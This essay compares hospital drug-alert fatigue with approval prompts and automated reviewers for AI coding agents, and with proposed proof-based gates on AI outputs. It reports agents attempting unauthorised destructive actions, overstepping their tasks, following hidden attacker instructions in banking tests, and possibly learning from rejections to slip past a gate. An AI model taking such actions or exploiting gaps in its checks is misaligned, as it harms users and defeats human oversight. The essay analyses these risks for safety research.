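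The strongest evidence for choosing alerts carefully comes from a Dutch trial by Bakker and others, which *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) summarises. Nine intensive care units switched, in random order, to alerts only for drug interactions that matter in intensive care. The random order helps separate the effect of the switch from other changes over time. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Monitoring also improved and patients spent less time in intensive care, according to *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024).

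Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, which introduced them in the other four. The 12% therefore measures the effect of having well-chosen alerts, not the effect of deleting poor ones. The main outcome also counted only combinations on the high-risk list, so it could not reveal harm from other interactions.

### Severity tiers and passive notices

Hospitals can also keep an alert but make it look less urgent. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one presented alerts differently by severity, with a hard stop for the most severe.

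| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts because the hard stop left them no way to continue with both drugs. The moderately severe alerts are a better test because doctors at both hospitals could override them, and those at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as many. Hard stops explain almost none of the overall difference. If the most severe alerts had been common, the tiered hospital's total would have been well above 29%.

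Doctors at the untiered hospital also accepted the most severe alerts over three times as often as the moderate ones, so they could partly tell the two apart without help. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected acceptance. The comparison also did not measure harm to patients or whether doctors were right to accept the alerts.

Acceptance rates measured at prescribing can also overstate the effect on patients. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a hospital that changed its severity tiers, alert design and time windows together. Doctors became four times as likely to accept an alert when prescribing (relative risk 4.02), but acceptance measured by the drugs patients received rose by only 16% (relative risk 1.16). Many patients had presumably avoided the flagged drug combination even before the change, for example because somebody stopped one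 of the drugs before the next dose.

Turning an alert into a passive notice avoids interrupting clinicians, but they respond to it much less. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded far more to interruptive prompts about helping patients quit smoking than to passive ones. In the earlier Leuven survey by Van De Sijpe and colleagues, only 27 of 173 doctors said they had opened the detailed information behind an interaction alert in the previous three months, so few of them would probably look for a passive notice. Passive notices are therefore best for information that doctors can miss without much risk.

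### Filters trained on past overrides

Hospitals have years of logs showing which alerts doctors overrode, and a model could learn from them which future alerts to hide. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies, published from 2013 to 2022, that used AI methods to improve hospital medication alerts. One, by Liu and others, used almost 3.5 million alerts from a US medical centre to predict how users would respond. Only two of the ten studies put their alerts into practice, and none tested its model on data from another hospital. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have shown that filters that learn each prescriber's responses are feasible. Feasibility at single sites is far from enough to show that the filters are safe.

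The main flaw in this method is that the logs record what doctors did, including their mistakes. At Leuven, doctors overrode 92.4% of alerts about combining a common type of blood thinner with another blood thinner, and the same share of alerts about drugs that speed up the breakdown of another medicine, which can stop it from working. When pharmacists reviewed these overrides, they recommended a change in 1.1% of the blood-thinner cases and 17.8% of the others (19 of 107). A model given only the drug pair and the override rate would treat the two alerts alike and hide both.

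Even a model that predicted every override perfectly would suppress the alerts that clinicians were wrong to override, so higher accuracy does not solve this problem. Learning each prescriber's habits could make it worse, since a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would receive the fewest.

Hiding an alert also removes later chances to catch the prescribing error. Leuven's pharmacists found the 88 patients on two blood thinners by reviewing overridden alerts, and a hidden alert would not appear in such a review. Retraining the model on newer data would not correct a mistake in hiding an alert either, because the log contains no response to hidden alerts.

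Pharmacists' decisions are better training data. Graafsma and colleagues describe two models that learned from pharmacists' past recommendations to change a prescription. Those records include orders that pharmacists judged to be wrong, but not the errors they missed.

Other systems look for likely prescribing errors instead of predicting overrides. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses one called MedAware. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it raised close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rule-based system and caused "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". If that means total changes, each new alert was about 800 times as likely to change a prescription, and at most one in 800 old alerts led to a change. If it means changes per alert, which is more plausible, total changes fell by about 92%, and the benefit depends on whether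 the lost changes mattered.

MedAware also finds errors that rules miss. In a study at two Boston medical centres, it raised 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have raised. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. A hospital might therefore gain more by adding such a system to a short list of good rules than by replacing the rules with it.

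### Counting the hazards that a change hides

Before relying on a filter, a hospital can test it by recording which alerts it would hide while still showing them all. Pharmacists then check a random sample of the alerts it would have hidden against patients' records. If they review 300 and find none that mattered, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such alerts matter.

An upper limit of 1% may not be reassuring enough. Leuven's new time windows removed about 200 alerts a day, and if 1% of those had been real hazards, the hospital would have hidden about two a day, or more than 700 a year. Reviewing 3,000 alerts without finding a real hazard would lower the limit to about 0.1%, or roughly 70 a year. That is about two weeks' worth of hidden alerts, a modest amount of work for a change that may last for years.

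## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

Few hospitals have let software decide which alerts doctors see, but the developers of AI coding agents have put similar filters into everyday use. A coding agent is software that uses a language model to write programs and act on the user's computer, for example by editing files, running tests or installing packages. Agents ask a person to approve actions that can do lasting damage, such as deleting a database. In 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on these requests and introduced a second AI model that can answer them in the user's place.

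### How an agent asks for permission

A developer might ask an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, proposes an edit and then needs to rerun the test from the command line. Because a command run there can do almost anything the user can, the agent first shows it to the user and waits. The user can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask about similar ones again.

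Agents differ in how often they ask for approval. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and asks only when an action would reach outside it. The user can then approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

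Approval prompts are soft stops. A developer who approves one unread is like a doctor who dismisses a drug alert unread. But a drug alert appears because a rule has detected a possible hazard, whereas an agent asks for approval of every action of a type that could be dangerous, so approving is usually the right choice.

### Approval rates

Users approve nearly all of these prompts. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Neither post explains how Anthropic measured the rate, so the rise could reflect a change in the users, the commands or the method.

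Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex. Like an override rate, an approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only that one approves 99.9% of them, close to the 100% of a user who reads none.

An attentive reviewer might approve nearly every action that prompts the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have prompted the user. A second AI model reviewed those 720 and approved 713, or 99%. The model can make mistakes, and OpenAI's employees may not be typical users, but the model doesn't get tired and it approved a larger share than Claude Code's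 users did.

Users also refuse prompts for reasons unrelated to safety. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts, and some of those refusals are therefore probably corrections to the agent's work.

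Anthropic contrasts that 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject. A plan is the agent's written proposal for a task, which it can present before changing any code. The contrast shows that users don't approve everything, but rejecting a plan is an ordinary step in improving it. Anthropic's documentation describes the "no" option as a way to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

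### Pre-approval rules and disabled prompts

Users' settings are better evidence that many find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules are narrow, such as one that allows a particular test command. Others allow every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program and therefore do nearly anything.

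Most approval rules may be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one. Otherwise, about half do.

Users can also turn the prompts off, and 25% of interactive sessions started with them off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, so it excludes these sessions. If a hospital let doctors switch off their alerts, its override rate would likewise exclude the alerts they no longer saw.

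Trębacz and colleagues report similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority of internal users had pre-approved every command starting with "python", and one had pre-approved launching Codex with no checks at all. Both companies published these figures to argue for automated review, so they had a reason to choose ones that make manual approval look bad. But the settings record what users did, so nobody has to interpret a click.

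Pre-approving actions or disabling prompts is not always careless, since some developers run agents on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value. Anthropic's figures do not separate these sessions from ones on a developer's main computer. Users may also supervise the agent by watching it and interrupting. New users let Claude Code run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an Anthropic study. Wu and colleagues, citing the company's usage data, add that experienced users run it without prompts more often but also interrupt it more often. Interrupting can correct a bad edit but may come too late to prevent a file's deletion.

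### The study of 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

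| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The check caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. The testers would also have been a poor backup for it, since they refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed (about 5%), compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Some dangerous commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

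Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This resembles alert fatigue, and the check's block rate stayed level over the same sessions, which suggests that the later commands were not harder to recognise. But fatigue within the session explains little of the overall result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. If all testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, so the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 approvals, or 4%.

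Even the decline may not be due to fatigue. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Longer sessions may also have involved different tasks. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to swap the prompt or how many testers saw at least 50 prompts. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to randomly assign the position of the dangerous command and make sure every tester reached it.

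So many testers may have approved early because they brought the habit from earlier work with agents or did not understand the command. The announcement gives no details of their experience. It describes them as professional testers, but one of its charts, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, labels them developers. They may also have realized that nothing in the test environment was worth protecting. Because they had nothing to lose, the study probably makes them look less careful than they are on their own projects. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual.

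Anthropic published the study to justify making its own product the default, and outside researchers have no access to the commands or the individual results. But only a very large bias could explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that a prompt alone does not make people read a command, but much weaker evidence of how often a developer would approve a disastrous command at work.

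### What independent studies found

University researchers have mostly asked developers about their own behaviour. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services.

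Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

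Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavier users both hear of more problems and approve more freely. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

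Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Alert fatigue would produce this decline, but so would learning which commands are safe. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests, which sounds more like overload than fatigue.

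Their answers also suggest that people ration their attention, as the nurses in Philadelphia seem to do. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Rationing works only if dangerous requests look different from the others. In the tester study, most people approved a clearly dangerous command, so rationing may protect people less than they think.

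Neither survey sampled developers at random, and both rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions; those discarded included duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and some from bots. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share who approve without reading may be higher than either survey suggests.

Reading the prompt does not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do to the files. Such a prompt is like an interaction alert with the same wording for every patient. The reports cannot show how much riskier it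 is to work without prompts, because they include only failures and the number of trouble-free sessions without prompts is unknown.

One independent experiment found much better human performance than Anthropic did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

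The conditions in Yan's experiment were easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. The same people might have refused far less often if they had first approved 50 harmless commands. The seven actions were also mild, and some participants may have welcomed them. For example, most approved an unrequested phone call to confirm a flight. The 13.6% and the 59.6% therefore measure different things, and neither is a general rate at which people catch an agent's mistakes.

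### An automated check in place of the prompt

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode for most individual and small-team customers, and Anthropic later extended this to its other plans. Commands that only read data and edits to project files usually go ahead without review, because they change nothing or are easy to reverse. A second AI model reviews most other actions before they run. It compares each action with what the user asked for and blocks those that are destructive, send data to places the user has not approved, or go beyond the request. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends users' broadest pre-approval rules, which would let commands skip this review.

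The check had two stages when Anthropic introduced it. A fast filter decided whether to stop an action, and a slower review reconsidered only the actions the filter had stopped. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted a dangerous action the user had not authorised.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
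| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the wrong blocks but let more dangerous actions through. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the two stages together separate dangerous actions from safe ones better than the filter alone, an improvement that raising the threshold alone would not produce. The miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

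Most blocks may be wrong even if the check rarely blocks harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, about 17% of its blocks are correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors were independent. The Gusto figure therefore does not show that the check caught anything dangerous.

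A wrong block disrupts a user less than a wrong hard stop disrupts a doctor, because the agent usually deals with it. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. In OpenAI's sample, Codex found another way in four of the seven cases that the reviewer denied, and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Users therefore answered three prompts instead of the 720 they would have answered without the reviewer.

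The harmful actions that automated checks miss matter more. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's check missed 11% of the commands in the tester study. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. In Yan's summary, automated systems let some of the harmful actions through. Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

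Anthropic calls the check's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every command carefully. It advises against relying on the check alone for high-stakes infrastructure. The comparison most favourable to auto mode, 89% against 13.6%, applies to people who behave like the testers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These results from real work support the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also exclude unflagged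 sessions. If auto mode led the safety systems to flag more harmless sessions, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode were no safer.

Both companies bring a person back in when the check repeatedly blocks actions. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Codex stops after repeated denials. These prompts are much rarer than the old ones and more likely to concern a real hazard, so they should be more worth reading.

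Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that people will read approval prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. One group reviewed all 18 of an agent's actions, seven of which went beyond the task. In a second group, an AI reviewer approved eight of the 18 by itself and left ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The second group approved 46% of those seven, about the same as the first group's 40%.

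A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random. The results still suggest that people may ask for a prompt to keep control and then say yes when it appears.

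## What the evidence implies for AI gates that reject many outputs

An approval prompt lets an action through as soon as the user says yes. Some AI safety researchers propose a stricter gate, which blocks any AI output that a verifier can't show to be safe. Such a gate could reject many safe outputs. Anyone able to override it would then be in much the same position as a doctor whose software raises mostly useless alerts.

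### The gatekeeper proposal

Dalrymple (2024) calls this gate a "gatekeeper" in *Safeguarded AI*, which he wrote to launch a research programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. The gatekeeper needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. For example, it might limit the probability that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. The verifier checks whether an output meets the specification, ideally by checking a proof. Researchers call approaches of this kind "guaranteed safe AI".

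Suppose an AI system will control part of an electricity grid. Engineers, with help from AI, write the model of the grid and a limit on the risk of a blackout. An AI system then searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit and submits it as a certificate, which a small program checks. People can verify that program by hand, so they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. If verification fails, a backup controller takes over, which does the job less well but meets the specification in a wider range of conditions.

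Dalrymple prefers proofs to tests because testers can only try a limited number of cases, and finding no problem in those gives little confidence about the rest. A proof can cover every starting condition in a defined range.

ARIA has since dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the skills anyway, according to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis from May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for producing verified software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity.

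Ammann gives no estimate of how often a gatekeeper would reject a safe output. The best available figures come from simpler gates, which check each of an AI agent's actions against written rules.

### What a failed proof means

If a sound verifier accepts a proof, the output meets the specification. A failed proof is much less informative, because it can happen for several reasons:

- The output is unsafe.
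- The output is safe, but the system did not find a proof in time or lacked a fact that the proof needed.
- The specification or the world model is wrong, so that a safe output breaks it.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a checker that examines each computer command before an AI agent runs it. The checker confirms that the syntax is correct, that the program exists and that the program accepts the options in the command. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 198 of 1,986 valid ones, or 10%. All 198 false rejections occurred because the checker had failed to extract a valid option from the program's help text.

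*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal system can certify every acceptable behaviour once behaviours become complex enough, so some safe outputs have no proof within a given system. This result gives little indication of how common such outputs are. In practice, time limits and missing facts probably cause more failed proofs.

Mistakes in a gate's specification are easy to make, as Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* when they used a language model to turn companies' written policies into automatic rules for customer-service agents. The policy "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the tools for looking up a user, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. The researchers' simple automatic checks for such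 defects repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One rule from their development work had no such defect but still refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in test runs that the agent had completed correctly without a gate.

A language model acting as the verifier can also apply a rule too literally. In one case from *PolicyGuard* (2026), the verifier required the agent to offer insurance again, with costs and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. The agent completed that task in all four trials without the verifier and in two of four with it.

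A faulty specification can also let a dangerous output through. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) stresses that a certificate proves only the condition somebody wrote down, not that the condition captures what safety requires. If the proof checker is sound, the gate's misses come from dangers that the specification or world model left out, so its detection rate mostly measures the quality of the specification. That quality is hard to estimate, because people cannot easily list the dangers they forgot.

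### The share of rejections that are right

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 10 of them dangerous. The gate detects 99% of dangerous outputs and falsely rejects 5% of safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9.9 | 499.5 | 509.4 |
| Passed | 0.1 | 9,490.5 | 9,490.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 509 outputs fail, and only 1.9% of them are dangerous, so a reviewer would have to examine about 51 rejections to find one dangerous output. A 5% false-rejection rate may be optimistic for a gate that requires proofs. If the system could not find a proof for half of the safe outputs, the gate would reject about 5,000 of them, and only 0.2% of all rejected outputs would be dangerous.

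The gate itself still works well, cutting the dangerous outputs in circulation from 10 to 0.1. By the cost rule for blocks, rejecting all 509 outputs is better than releasing them all if a dangerous output is more than about 50 times as bad as the loss of a safe one, which is usually true for serious hazards. Problems start when people can release outputs the gate has rejected.

### Protection after overrides

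A correct rejection protects nobody if someone overrides it. The protection that a gate actually provides is therefore

protection = detection rate × chance that a correct rejection stands

With a 99% detection rate, the results are:

| Chance that people override a correct rejection | Protection | Dangerous outputs released, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.1 |
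| 86% | 14% | 8.6 |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 |

Eighty-six percent of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. They were answering a routine prompt, and more of them might have stopped if they had seen a notice that a verifier had rejected the command.

Once people override even a modest share of a gate's correct rejections, a better detector adds little protection. If they override half, raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than half a percentage point of protection, while reducing overrides to 40% adds about ten points. If people override more than about 19% of the 99% gate's correct rejections, a gate that detects only 80% of dangerous outputs, but whose correct rejections are never overridden, protects better.

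The override rate in the formula covers only correct rejections, so it cannot be calculated from a log of all rejections. Similarly, an approval rate does not show whether users read the prompts. A perfect reviewer would release only the safe outputs, about 98% of the 509 rejections, and protection would still be 99%. A reviewer who released 98% without looking would have the same release rate in the log but provide about 2% protection.

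### The argument from alarms

The record of alarms in hospitals and plants suggests an argument against relying on such a gate:

1. Most of its rejections will be false.
2. People with the authority to override rejections will learn this.
3. They will come to override by habit.
4. The gate will therefore protect far less than its detection rate suggests.

Whether most rejections are false depends on how common dangerous outputs are. The example assumes 1 in 1,000, but bad outputs are far more common in most published tests of AI gates. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checked an AI agent's completed work on 229 retail tasks, 137 of which the agent had got wrong. It rejected 99 results, and 83 of those rejections (84%) were right. The other 16 were among the 92 correct results. With the same error rates but only one wrong result in 1,000, about 0.35% of rejections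 would be right.

Rule-breaking was also common in the airline tests by Yu and colleagues. Without a gate, 66% of the agent's calls that changed a record (234 of 353) broke the airline's policy, or 37% under a looser reading of the rule on customers' confirmation. At a base rate of 66%, a gate with the error rates from the worked example would be right in 97% of its rejections. The tests used a fairly small AI model, and a more capable one might break fewer rules.

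The argument is therefore strongest for rare hazards and for AI systems that already behave well. If better training makes dangerous outputs ten times rarer and the gate stays the same, the share of its rejections that are correct falls from 1.9% to about 0.2%. Similarly, a skilled operator's alarms become less reliable because the operator prevents most of the hazards.

The laboratory experiments on false alarms are good evidence that people learn how reliable an alarm is, but the students in them had practised with feedback or had accurate figures on the alarm's errors. People who override an AI gate will often get poor feedback, because harm from a released output may appear months later or somewhere else. Someone who releases a dangerous output and sees no harm will probably count the rejection as false. The same happens with drug alerts, since most patients who take a dangerous combination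 come to no visible harm. People may therefore come to think that a gate is less reliable than it is.

The evidence that habit causes overrides is weaker. Residents in Rotterdam could not remember alerts they had just overridden, and some doctors in Leuven typed the usual explanation for patients it did not fit. But when a Boston hospital halved its interaction alerts, doctors accepted only slightly more of the most severe ones, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Overriding is evidently common even among people the system has not yet worn down. Still, a correct rejection fails to stop the output whether someone overrides it out of habit, haste or misunderstanding.

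The best evidence against the conclusion comes from the American air traffic controllers and the nurses in the larger Philadelphia study, who seem to have coped well with frequent false alarms. Both groups had information that their alarms did not use, such as the radar screen or knowledge of the child.

Whether an AI gate's overseers would have such information depends on the output. A developer can quickly see that a command only runs the tests. To judge 2,000 lines of new code or a power grid controller, a person would have to do work that the verifier could not finish. The students who stopped ignoring alarms could check each one in 8 to 14 seconds. If a check takes an afternoon, people are more likely to assume that a rejection is false, because nearly all rejections turn out to be.

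The alarm evidence gives good reason to expect that people will release a substantial share of correctly rejected outputs, but only when dangerous outputs are rare and the people who can override the gate want the output and have no quick way to check it. The evidence does not establish how large that share would be.

### Gates without overrides

A designer can avoid the problem by letting nobody override the gate, so every correct rejection stands, at least in theory. A block in Philadelphia's hospitals halved the reordering of a dangerous drug combination, even though clinicians could still get exceptions.

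The gate also blocks some safe outputs, and four patients in that trial got a needed drug late or not at all. This matters less when there is an acceptable fallback. If a grid's AI controller fails verification, the backup controller keeps the power on at a somewhat higher cost. A medical researcher whose one promising design the gate rejects has no fallback and has a strong reason to look for a way around it.

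German workers tampered with machine guards, but people could avoid an AI gate by using a system that has none. Dalrymple recognises this, and makes it a goal of the programme to show that gated systems can compete with ordinary ones. His plan to prevent a race towards ungated systems relied partly on international cooperation, which Ammann now considers less likely. A gate without overrides could then work well on the outputs it checks, but protect only the users who accept its rejections.

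Another option is to block only when the gate cannot be wrong. Althoubi suggests blocking commands that have invalid syntax or name a program that does not exist, and only warning about options that the checker does not recognise. The blocking checks never rejected a valid command. They caught half of the invalid ones because exactly half of the invalid commands in the benchmark had one of those two errors. These checks add little protection, since the commands they block would usually have failed anyway. The checker does not check whether a command is a good idea, so it would admit a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

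A designer could instead give override power to someone who does not need the output. Leuven's pharmacists, who had no patient waiting, found 88 dangerous errors that doctors had let through. Independent reviewers of an AI gate would still see about 50 false rejections for each correct one, so they could also learn to distrust it, but they would have no deadline pushing them to approve outputs.

### Revising and resubmitting

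When software blocks a doctor's order, the doctor has to spend time on a phone call or a new prescription, but an AI system can revise its output and try again in seconds. In Dalrymple's proposal, AI systems check whether their outputs are verifiable and keep revising until they are. OpenAI's coding agent already does something similar, and found another way in four of the seven cases where the automated reviewer turned it down.

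Revision can remove most false rejections before a person sees them. Suppose that each new version of a safe output again has a 5% chance of rejection, that each new version of a dangerous output remains dangerous and has a 1% chance of passing, and that all these chances are independent. For the 10,000 outputs in the example:

| Attempts allowed | Safe outputs still rejected | Dangerous outputs still rejected | Share of final rejections that are right | Dangerous outputs passed |
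|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499.5 | 9.9 | 1.9% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 28% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 89% | 0.3 |

After three attempts, a person would see about 11 rejections instead of 509, and most would be real. This improvement is much larger than any hospital has achieved by rewriting its alerts, and it is the most important difference between an AI gate and an alarm.

Assuming independence overstates the improvement, because a faulty rule rejects every version of a safe output whose approval depends on it. If half of the false rejections came from such rules and all the others disappeared on the second attempt, about 250 would remain, and only about 4% of the final rejections would be correct.

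Yu and colleagues describe a false rejection that revision cannot fix. They tested their rules on simulated banking tasks. In some tasks, an attacker had hidden instructions in the data the agent read. One rule let the agent pay only accounts the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The agent cannot get the payment through by rewording it, so someone has to tell it the account number.

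Even so, the gate helped in their airline tests. Violations fell from 66% to 2.6% of calls that changed a record, and the agent became significantly more likely to complete the same task correctly in all of two, three or four trials. In the banking tasks without an attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79% to 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers work for a company and tested their own system, and their paper has not yet passed peer review.

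Resubmission also gives dangerous outputs more chances. At a 1% chance per attempt, about one in ten would get through within ten attempts. The chance could rise with each attempt if the AI system learns from its rejections what the gate looks for. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple argues that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to exploit than feedback from tests, because a proof has to hold for every case. An AI system could still exploit gaps in the specification. In 8 of 288 attack trials by Yu and colleagues, the agent diverted the attacker's payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the rule allowed. Althoubi explicitly assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and does not try to get past the check.

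### Rejections that come with a reason

A horn gives an operator no way to judge whether the hazard is real, but a failed proof can sometimes come with a counterexample, a specific situation in which the output would break the specification. For the grid controller, that might be a cold evening when two power lines fail and the controller overloads a third. Dalrymple wants his system to return counterexamples or informative error messages, and Ammann wants to feed them into the next search for a proof.

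A counterexample makes a rejection much easier to check, because an engineer can consider whether the two lines could fail together and run that case in a simulator. Based on the evidence on checkable alarms, counterexamples should preserve attention better than reminders to take the gate seriously.

Many failed proofs will have no counterexample, though, because a search may run out of time before it finds either a proof or a case that breaks the specification. A gate should therefore report "shown to be unsafe" separately from "not shown to be safe". Suppose that all 9.9 dangerous rejections in the example came with a counterexample, and so did a tenth of the false ones because the world model allowed impossible situations. About 17% of the rejections with a counterexample would then be right, compared with 1.9% of all rejections, so people would have good reason to read them. In practice,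 though, some dangerous outputs would probably fall in the larger "not shown to be safe" group, where few people would look for them.

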